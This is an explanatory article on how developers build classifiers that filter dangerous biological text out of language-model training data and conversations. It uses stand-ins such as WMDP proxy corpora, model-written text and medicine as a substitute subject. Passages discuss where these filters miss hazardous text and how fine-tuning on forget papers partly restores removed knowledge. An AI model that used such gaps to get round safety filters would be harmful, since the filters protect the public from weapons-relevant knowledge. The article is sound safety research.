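# Stand-in data for training filters that detect dangerous text

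## What hazard filters are and why they are trained on stand-ins

A hazard filter is a program that scores text for dangerous technical content, such as instructions that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use the scores to decide which documents a model may learn from and which messages may pass between a model and its users. Most of these filters are classifiers, which learn to tell dangerous text from harmless text by training on examples of both. This works well for spam, which is easy to collect in bulk, but genuine text about building weapons is scarce, sometimes secret, and risky to gather in one place. Developers therefore use stand-ins, meaning any material that replaces genuinely dangerous text in training, calibrating or testing a filter.

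### Where filters work

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection, most of it from the web. Before this stage, a filter scans the collection and drops documents that score too high for hazard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million web documents, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. They focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and alter. A developer cannot supervise such a model after release, so the safest approach is to keep it from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

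A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also screen conversations. The filter scores what the user types, what the model writes, or both, and blocks the exchange if the score is too high. Screening covers a gap left by cleaning the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

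The same classifier design can screen conversations and filter pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, took a type of classifier that their company, Anthropic, had developed for screening conversations and ran it over pretraining documents. Mistakes are harder to fix in pretraining, because a document wrongly left out stays out until someone pays for another training run, whereas a developer can loosen an over-strict conversation filter in an afternoon.

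### From labelled examples to a running filter

Builders start by collecting examples and labelling each one hazardous or harmless. They train the classifier on most of them, adjusting its parameters until hazardous examples tend to get high scores and harmless ones low scores. They then choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes or blocks a text. They test the filter on examples they held back from training, and then run it on the real stream of documents or messages. In practice they repeat these steps several times.

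Computing cost shapes the design of hazard filters as much as accuracy does. The best-scoring classifier that Chen and colleagues tested used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, and was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining collection, so they scanned the documents with a much smaller classifier. O'Brien and colleagues first checked each document against a list of keywords. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of their pretraining collection, passed without further checks, and the classifier judged only the rest. They estimate that building and running the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation required to train the model.

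Where to set the threshold is a policy choice, because a lower threshold catches more of the target material but also discards more harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their main classifier. If the score is read as a probability, this means discarding documents with only about a 1% chance of being hazardous. At that threshold, the pipeline removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training, which draws heavily on scientific text. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed about 2%.

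### Error rates and the base rate

Four measures describe how well a filter sorts text. Recall is the share of hazardous texts that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hazardous. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

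It is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all scanned text that is truly hazardous.

Suppose a collection holds a million documents, of which 100 are hazardous, and a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter catches 95 of the hazardous documents and also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Only 95 of the roughly 10,100 flagged documents are hazardous, so precision is about 1% and F1 is about 0.02. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten thousand for half of the flagged documents to be hazardous.

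In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same filter has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the documents are hazardous. Test sets are usually rich in positives, because a test with one positive in ten thousand would need an enormous number of documents to measure anything. In the set that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filters, about 36% of the documents counted as positive. Readers can learn little about precision in use from a precision or F1 figure on a set like that unless they also know the false-positive rate on ordinary text and have some idea of the base rate there.

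The harm from low precision depends on where the filter is used. Wrongly flagging 10,000 documents in a pretraining collection of a million loses 1% of the data. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter. Their strictest version dropped every document that the keyword list caught, 8.4% of the pretraining collection, and average scores on general-knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point. In a chat service, the same error rate would block 10,000 legitimate exchanges per million, most of them probably from students, nurses and biologists.

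### Why builders avoid the real material

Few institutions have labelled examples of genuinely dangerous text. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on and had to generate some. Expert labour is also expensive. WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge close to weapons-relevant knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues regard it as a fairly harmless proxy, and expect that assembling a genuinely hazardous collection would take expertise that is much harder to find.

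Law is another obstacle. Governments classify some weapons information, especially nuclear designs, and export-control rules restrict some technical data that is not secret. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had outside lawyers check the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* against US arms-traffic and export rules before publication, even though experts had already removed whatever they judged sensitive. A collection of the removed material would face a much stricter legal review.

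A labelled collection of dangerous text can also help attackers, because it saves them from searching a vast literature for the dangerous parts. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for not building a dataset of sensitive information directly. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the data their filters had removed, even though it came from public sources and the filters targeted only proxy knowledge.

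### Four kinds of stand-in

A proxy corpus is a set of published, lawful documents on topics close to the hazard, labelled as if they were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier largely on one. Proxy corpora are useful because they contain real scientific writing, but most of their positive labels are strictly false. For example, a journal article on how a virus replicates would be labelled hazardous even though it doesn't explain how to make a weapon.

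A substitute subject is one, such as medicine, that researchers filter in place of the dangerous one to test a method. Li and colleagues supplied similar material for work on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Their document sets on economics, law and physics let researchers practise removing a subject. Results on a substitute subject can show that a technique works, but not whether anyone could define the limits of the dangerous subject as clearly.

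An institution that holds the real material can share a reduced form of it. Its experts may remove the dangerous passages from genuine documents, or write an indicator list, which describes the signs of dangerous content without including the content itself. Developers have built a classifier for nuclear-weapons conversations from such a list.

A language model writes near-hazard text when told to imitate dangerous material without making it usable. Builders often use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Chen and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer WMDP questions and counted the answers as harmful documents. Near-hazard text is easy to produce in large amounts, but it contains patterns typical of the model that wrote it, and nobody can be sure it is unusable unless an expert checks it.

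### Training, calibrating and testing

Reports that a filter was "built on" stand-ins often don't distinguish between training, calibration and testing. In training, the filter learns the boundary between dangerous and harmless text from the stand-ins, so poor ones teach it the wrong boundary. In calibration, the builder uses stand-ins to choose a threshold or adjust the scores so that the error rates are acceptable in use. Poor calibration material can put the threshold in the wrong place, so that even a good filter blocks far too much or too little. In testing, poor stand-ins leave the builder unable to tell whether the filter is good.

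Chen and colleagues used different data to train their filter, test it, and measure its effect. They trained their chosen classifier on labelled harmful and harmless text, then tested it and several rivals on model-written answers. To compare thresholds, they pretrained models on data filtered at different settings and measured what those models still knew, using WMDP questions for harmful knowledge and ordinary benchmarks for harmless knowledge. The classifier with the highest F1 on the model-written test, 0.96, brought no benefit when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data. The resulting models did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest distribution shift as a possible cause, meaning that the test text differed from the text the filter met in use.

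### WMDP and its document sets

Much of the research on stand-ins relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants. The first release had 4,157 questions, the figure given in the Center for AI Safety's web summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The makers later cut the set to 3,668, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. According to the project's change notes, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, they did this partly because some cybersecurity questions were too long and some biology questions had too little dual-use potential (the potential to be used for harm as well as good).

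Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three bands: harmless general science, expert knowledge that leads towards a weapon, and working weapons instructions. WMDP's questions come from the middle band. The question writers first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts removed any question they thought sensitive, and two further experts screened each biology and chemistry question for the same problem. Li and colleagues reason that a model without the middle band of knowledge is unlikely to have the most dangerous band. They don't claim the reverse, since a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together.

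Models can answer some WMDP questions without the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore reported results on the other 868 questions. A drop in the full-set score can reflect lost skill at taking multiple-choice tests as well as lost knowledge.

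Li and colleagues provide two document collections alongside the questions in both biology and cybersecurity; they did not attempt unlearning in chemistry. The "forget" set holds text on the subject that the model should lose, and the "retain" set holds text on neighbouring subjects that it should keep. In biology, the forget set contains 24,453 papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature, including those used to write the questions. The retain set contains 66,360 papers on general biology, chosen to avoid the question topics. For the cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage for offensive detail from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored 9 or more, so the set is itself partly the product of a filter.

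Researchers made these forget and retain sets for unlearning, but the sets also give filter builders the positives and negatives they need, with a hard boundary between them. Researchers still use them for unlearning as well. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses the WMDP collections as its forget set.

Material in the middle band is closely related to ordinary virology as well as to the hazard, so removing knowledge of one can damage knowledge of the other. The first unlearning experiments exposed this drawback. When Li and colleagues removed the forget-set knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its score on the biology questions fell from 64% to 31%. Its overall score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, hardly changed, but its score on the virology part fell from 52% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Li and colleagues attributed this partly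 to using general encyclopedia text, rather than their own biology retain set, to mark what the model should keep.

Whether the middle band is a fair substitute for the far one depends on how well performance on stand-ins carries over to real hazardous text. In one early check, Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had kept back as too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, but the private questions came from the same writing process and had the same format, and the check measured what a model knows. A filter has to recognise a dangerous document among millions of others, and it may fail at that even where the questions are a good proxy.

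The other question concerns handling risk, the chance of harm from collecting, storing, labelling or sharing the material used to build a filter. Builders use stand-ins largely to reduce this risk, but whether they succeed depends on the stand-in. A set of published papers adds little risk because the papers are already available in libraries. A helpful-only model told to write convincing near-hazard text could produce text that is actually hazardous.

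## Published dual-use research as training material

Published papers are the easiest stand-in to collect. Specialists wrote them, using much of the vocabulary of a dangerous document in the same field. To make a proxy corpus, developers label some of these papers as hazardous and contrast them with harmless papers on related subjects.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a useful example because its makers published most of their steps. O'Brien and colleagues observed that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

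### What makes a paper close to a hazard

The papers came from the WMDP collections, made by Li and colleagues, who counted knowledge as close to a hazard if it was a precursor, neighbour or component of it. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a precursor because it leads towards designing new ones. In chemistry, where questions on one topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, Li and colleagues used neighbours, which are questions near the boundary of the sensitive material. A cyberweapon has several components, so they asked about each one separately and preferred those with mainly offensive uses.

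These definitions apply to exam questions, while papers followed a simpler rule. The forget set, which serves as the hazardous class, includes the question writers' source papers, and the retain set excludes anything that matched keywords for the benchmark's topics. A paper's label therefore reflects its topic and whether question writers used it, not how much it would help an attacker.

Li and colleagues also wanted topics that were informative about the hazard but safe to publish, and these aims conflict. They acknowledge that a public benchmark cannot list every area of dual-use biology. For one stage of a biological attack, they included only historical material because they judged further detail too sensitive. A proxy corpus built this way is likely to have the least material on the most dangerous topics.

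### Collecting the training documents

O'Brien and colleagues started from the biology forget and retain papers. They divided their documents into sets for training, tuning (validation), and testing. The three sets contain 20,119 of the 24,453 forget papers, including 15,231 in the training set.

These collections consist almost entirely of scientific papers, whereas the text to be filtered was mostly a crawl of the English-language web. O'Brien and colleagues thought papers were plausibly the most common source of the knowledge they wanted to remove, but that it could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, where a classifier trained only on papers might miss it. They added three kinds of document to reduce this distribution shift.

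The first addition was rewritten papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, rewrote each forget paper three times, along with a sample of the general biology papers. Each rewrite was a lecture transcript, an exam or an article, and the prompts included examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. The aim was to teach the classifier to recognise the subject in any genre. All the rewrites of a paper went into the same set as the original, so that the test set would not contain rewritten copies of training documents.

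They also added WMDP's collections on offensive cybersecurity, economics, law and physics as examples of harmless text. Li and colleagues had labelled the cybersecurity collection as material to forget, but it counts as harmless here because the filter targets only biology.

The last addition was real web pages. O'Brien and colleagues tuned a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, until its judgements matched the validation labels well. They then had it label about 75,000 web documents that their keyword list had flagged. These were the right kind to train on because the classifier would score only flagged documents when in use.

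About four-fifths of the web documents went into the training set, which held 198,184 documents in all:

| Kind of document | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original text from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

About 90% of the hazardous examples are forget papers or rewrites of forget papers. The rewrites vary the style but add no new subject matter, since each starts from the facts in one paper. The web documents add new subject matter, but Llama 3.3 70B labeled them using a prompt tuned to agree with the labels on the papers. In effect, it labeled a web page hazardous if the page resembled the forget set.

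The rewriting may also have taught the classifier to detect model-written text instead of hazardous content. About 68% of the hazardous training examples are rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 14% of the harmless ones, so a classifier can lower its training error by treating that model's style as a sign of hazard. This would not help it classify web pages written by people. The hazardous examples among the labelled web documents should counteract the problem because they are ordinary web text, but they make up only a tenth of the hazardous class. Rewriting equal shares of both classes would have removed the imbalance.

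### The keyword list

The first stage of the filter is a list of 6,178 scientific terms. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract terms unlikely to appear in general text from each of the 15,231 forget papers in the training set, then check whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, a cut-off they chose by trying several values on the validation set. A term could therefore pass even if it was more common in harmless biology papers than in the forget papers. They published a random sample of 100 terms, much of which is everyday vocabulary from immunology and molecular biology.

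Two listed terms are enough to flag a document. Looking up words needs only ordinary processors, so this stage costs almost nothing.

On test documents from the WMDP collections and their rewrites, the list had 98.0% recall and 58.3% precision. When O'Brien and colleagues added the web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%. They concluded that the filter was probably removing the vast majority of proxy documents.

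That conclusion holds for papers and rewritten papers, but the test gives little information about web pages. Every web document in the test set was there because the keyword list had flagged it, so the list could not miss any of the hazardous ones and was bound to flag all the harmless ones. As expected, the published figures imply that adding the web documents raised the number of false alarms by about 6,600, close to the 6,637 harmless web documents in the test set. The fall in precision and the near-perfect recall on the web portion therefore result from how the researchers chose the documents.

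Llama 3.3 70B's labels give a better estimate of precision on web text. The model labelled about 11% of the flagged web documents as hazardous, so about 89% were false alarms by its standard. Estimating recall on web text would require labelling a sample of the 92% of pretraining documents that the list did not flag, and O'Brien and colleagues report no such sample.

### The classifier

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, an open model that is far smaller than a chatbot and suited to sorting text. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on the 198,184 documents in a single pass. They also tried two older models of the same family, which performed worse, probably because ModernBERT can process longer passages, up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier scores longer documents in chunks, and a document fails if any chunk scores above the threshold, so long documents have more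 chances to fail.

O'Brien and colleagues published no precision, recall or F1 for this classifier. They could have calculated all three from their test set of 30,330 documents, but they report scores only for the keyword list. Readers therefore can't tell how often the classifier is wrong, whether it does worse on web pages than on papers, or whether it learned the shortcut described above.

The amount of web text the small classifier removed gives some indirect evidence. The keyword list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 11% of its sample of flagged documents as hazardous, so filtering with Llama would have removed about 0.96% of the collection. At a threshold of 0.5, the small classifier removed 0.94%, using a fraction of the compute. The similar totals don't show that the two models would have removed the same documents, and both could make the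 same mistakes.

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, which made the classifier a fairly weak check on the keyword list. In the final phase of training, it removed a little over half of the documents the list had flagged, compared with about a fifth at a threshold of 0.5. They kept tuning to a minimum to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their own data.

The whole pipeline ran in about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. Generating synthetic text took more computation than any other step, about half of the total for the filter.

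### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. Half of the final phase was web text, and the rest was academic papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer material. They included more science in this phase than a comparable project had, so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference. They also replaced documents that failed the filter in this phase with ones the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant.

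The researchers tested the models' knowledge in two formats. The multiple-choice format used the 868 WMDP biology questions that models could not guess from the answer choices alone. The cloze format used 1,076 questions and never showed the model the choices side by side. Instead, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and took the most probable as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% in either format.

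The table shows the results for each combination of filters. "Two-stage" means the keyword list followed by the classifier. The general score is an average over four standard tests of knowledge and language.

| Filter on web text | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average proxy score | Average general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
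| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so a fall from about 40% to 30% means the filters removed roughly 60 to 65% of the proxy knowledge, measured as the score above chance. The filtered models scored within two points of chance on cloze questions but stayed 9 to 12 points above it on multiple-choice questions, where the filters removed only a third to a half of the advantage over guessing.

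O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored low because they had seen fewer exam-style documents and were worse at taking tests. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had first screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the proxy questions and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model's lower score reflects missing knowledge.

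Filtering at all mattered more than whether the filter had one stage or two. The keyword list alone gave the lowest average proxy score, and adding the classifier at both stages raised it by only 0.6 points. General scores were slightly higher when the classifier restored harmless science in the final phase, but most of that gain came from one test, which asks the model to predict the last word of a passage. MMLU scores were about the same as or slightly lower than the unfiltered model's. Gaps of a point or less between filters are probably noise, since the model with keyword-only filtering throughout scores 35.4% on the multiple-choice questions in one of the paper's tables and 34.7% in another.

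In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues said they were surprised by how little the models suffered from losing about a tenth of their training data, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their general tests support this for knowledge far from the hazard but give less information about nearby subjects. Their separate biology scores cover high-school and college biology but leave out virology and medical genetics, because those overlap with the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment did most of its unintended damage in virology, so a filter could have done similar damage that these scores would not show.

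It is also unclear how much of the material needed to be removed. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained on data filtered at the 0.5 threshold, which removed less than 1% of the web text, but their comparison of filters does not include that model. If its proxy score were also about 30%, the stricter filters would not have needed to remove most of the documents they did.

### Shared sources for the filter and the test

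The same collection of papers was used at nearly every stage of this work. Forget papers supplied the terms for the keyword list and, with their rewrites, most of the classifier's hazardous examples. Labels on forget papers guided the prompt that Llama 3.3 70B used to label web pages. The WMDP question writers had also drawn on papers from this set, so the filter's training data and the test of its success share a source.

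O'Brien and colleagues made a second test by having a language model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of forget papers. Without access to the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. This confirms the WMDP result with different questions, but it isn't an independent check because the questions cover the same literature.

O'Brien and colleagues also used the forget papers to attack their own models in the paper's main experiment, which tested whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by training a released model further. They trained their finished models on about 300 million tokens from the forget set. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the original unfiltered model's. A model protected by another method, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a subject, returned to the unfiltered level after a little of this training.

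In a follow-up experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on the 80,000 documents from the final phase that their classifier had scored as most hazardous, instead of on the forget papers, which are the benchmark's sources. For the same amount of text, the forget papers raised benchmark scores more, especially in the cloze format. The researchers conclude that the forget papers make a demanding test of the filter. One would also expect this result if the benchmark mainly measures familiarity with the forget papers and others like them, and measures familiarity with other material on the same subject less well.

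Li and colleagues did not publish which question came from which paper, so outside researchers can't easily remove the source papers from the filter's training data and check whether the result holds. They thought many of the source papers were probably in the training data of the models they tested, because the papers are open-access. If the same is true here, part of the drop in scores could come from the filter deleting the papers that contain the answers. Academic papers made up 23% of the final phase. O'Brien and colleagues released versions of their models saved before that phase, and testing those would show how much the filter achieves on web text alone.

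### If the hazard lies outside the papers

The benchmark result would look the same whether or not the filter caught most of the genuinely dangerous text. Suppose a share *s* of the hazardous documents on the web resemble the forget papers, so that the keyword list catches 98% of them. Suppose the rest have no more of the listed vocabulary than an average web page, which the list flags 8.4% of the time. Then:

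recall on hazardous text = 0.98*s* + 0.084(1 − *s*)

The list catches 89% of the hazardous documents if *s* is 90%, but 53% if *s* is 50%. The benchmark scores would not show this difference, because the questions don't cover anything in the missed documents.

*s* is probably high in biology. Someone writing about dangerous work with pathogens is likely to use the terms that virologists use, and a filter that flags any document with two of 6,178 listed terms flags a wide range of text. The drop in scores also shows that a filter built from papers can remove this knowledge from a collection of mostly web text.

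Li and colleagues deliberately left out the material they judged most sensitive, so the corpus doesn't cover hazards found only there. It probably also lacks practical know-how that seldom reaches journals. The web collection was in English, so the study provides no evidence about other languages. The check on withheld questions, described earlier, gives only limited reassurance about these gaps.

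Some of the benchmark score also measures something other than knowledge of the subject, which makes it a less reliable guide to how much dangerous knowledge a filter has removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite the forget papers with deliberate errors and adding the results to the training data. In one version, the errors were subtle enough to escape a non-expert. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' proxy scores. The false papers couldn't have taught the models the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

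O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They name their experimental setting as the main one. They used text-only models of a single size that weren't trained to follow instructions, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on biological proxy knowledge. They say that WMDP measures factual knowledge related to biological risk and doesn't directly measure the ability to cause harm. They also say that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much in absolute terms for an attacker who already has the equipment. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, warned that relying on it alone could give "a false sense of model safety" after unlearning, and the same applies to filtering.

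## Another subject in place of the dangerous one

Researchers who mainly want to study filtering can avoid weapons science by working on a substitute subject. For example, they try to keep a model from learning medicine, then measure how much medicine it still learned and what else it lost.

Researchers can use a substitute subject, such as medicine, to learn which classifier to build, how to label its examples and what happens as models grow. The subject has abundant text and public exams, and researchers can publish nearly everything. However, a filter for medicine catches only medicine, so this approach, unlike a proxy corpus, doesn't produce a filter for the real hazard.

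### Why medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew as little medicine as possible but kept their usual knowledge of biology. They used medicine in place of a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and a filter cannot lower a score that is already at the level of guessing. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, about a quarter of the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In early trials, even their largest models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that contains more biomedical writing.

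Biology stands in for legitimate science, the neighbouring knowledge that a real filter is most likely to damage. Rathi and Radford drew the border between medicine and biology mostly from the topics of three medical exams. They counted virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics as medical, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. They later used the same exams to measure how well the filter worked. That overlap would weaken a claim about a real hazard, but it does little harm in a comparison of methods, because the border is the same for every method.

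### Labelling single tokens

A document filter must keep or drop a whole page, and many pages mix subjects. According to Rathi and Radford's final classifier, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. They therefore filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank placeholder replaces each one so that the model never reads it.

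Token filtering needs training text with every medical token marked, and none was available. Rathi and Radford produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for studying the inner workings of language models. It breaks a model's internal activity at each token into thousands of features. Most features are inactive at any one token, and many respond to a single recognisable theme. Rathi and Radford used a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, rather than training their own.

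They had one language model write a short description of what each feature responds to, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the description was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained. A token counted as medical if two or more of these features responded to it at least four standard deviations above their average. They required two because some features respond to health in general and also to ordinary biochemistry.

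They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This lets the label cover a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", and not only its last word. They chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the results, and they describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways.

### A small classifier that reads both ways

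Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining collection would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. They labelled 128,000 documents, roughly three-quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. From these they sampled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

Whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term depends on the words on both sides of it. An ordinary language model reads in only one direction, so they trained two small ones, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and joined their internal representations of each token. They then fitted a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in these joined representations into a score. They left the language models unchanged while fitting the probe, reasoning that such a simple formula is less likely to pick up accidental patterns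 in noisy labels.

The table shows how F1 rose as they changed the design:

| Model under the probe | F1 on papers and web pages | F1 on web pages only |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, unchanged | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small model trained on educational web text | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-directional pair, 61 million parameters each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
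| Enlarged to 113 million parameters | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Enlarged to 224 million parameters (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

O'Brien and colleagues chose ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, for their classifier. Small models trained for the task beat it here. The comparison is not quite fair, because Rathi and Radford only fitted a probe to its existing representations, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained the model itself on their labelled documents.

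Rathi and Radford also checked whether classifiers with a higher F1 made better filters. They set each classifier in the table to remove 20% of all tokens, trained models on the filtered data, and found that the higher-scoring classifiers removed medical knowledge with less loss of other knowledge. Chen and colleagues' highest-scoring classifier had not shown this benefit, perhaps because they tested it on model-written answers, while Rathi and Radford tested on web pages from the same collection that the filter would later scan.

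The document classifier is a probe fitted to the same representations, using Claude Sonnet 4's labels for whole documents. It reached an F1 of 0.941 on web pages, higher than the token classifier's 0.894, but the two scores measure different tasks. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical by the sparse-autoencoder labels, so removing even a correctly flagged document can discard a good deal of non-medical text.

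### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. They measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not met before, on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from other fields. They then converted the medical loss into a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

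For the largest models, removing tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for filtering documents. This means the model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The amount of training text grew with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and a 61-million-parameter model took about one nine-hundredth of the compute of the largest. If the unfiltered models cover the same range of sizes, the 7,000 comes from extending their trend well below the smallest of them. The gap between token and document filtering is much too wide for an error in that extrapolation to reverse the ranking.

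The other tests gave similar results. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams. Their scores on other science and on general subjects did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the token-filtered models' free-form answers to common health questions ten to twenty times lower on correctness than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect.

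A single threshold could have favoured one method by chance, so Rathi and Radford also tested removing between 3% and 50% of tokens in models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology. The filter was about ten times less effective when they switched it on only after 40% of training.

Developers may worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot learn to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

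### Wrong and weak labels

Medicine comes with good labels, and a real hazard probably would not. Rathi and Radford simulated poor labelling by flipping the final classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability *a* and they flip each label with probability *r*, the new error rate is:

error = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

The classifier's accuracy was 0.89, an error rate of 11%. Flipping one label in ten raised the error rate to about 19%. Small increases near the starting rate weakened the filter a lot, but further errors made less difference once the rate was high.

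Lowering the filter's threshold was a partial remedy. It removed nearly all the medical text, but also much harmless text. Larger models learned enough from what remained to recover most of their other abilities, though heavier filtering still worsened performance on everything. This approach therefore suits developers who can spare the computing power to train larger models.

Random flips are a mild error because they leave every branch of medicine mostly covered. A labeller who doesn't recognise a branch of a subject will miss all of it, and lowering the threshold may not help if the classifier gives that branch very low scores. Two further experiments are closer to this situation.

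In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token took the label of the text around it. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. In the other, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled half of the training set, and the 224-million-parameter model learned from those labels. The larger classifier outperformed the weak one at the token level but was consistently worse at the document level. This may be partly because half of the training set holds about four million sampled tokens but only 64,000 documents.

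These results matter for real hazards because Rathi and Radford doubt that sparse autoencoders made for small models would have features fine enough to label harder subjects. If the features are too coarse, a developer could ask experts to label whole documents or sentences instead and still train a token classifier.

### Other subjects, same method

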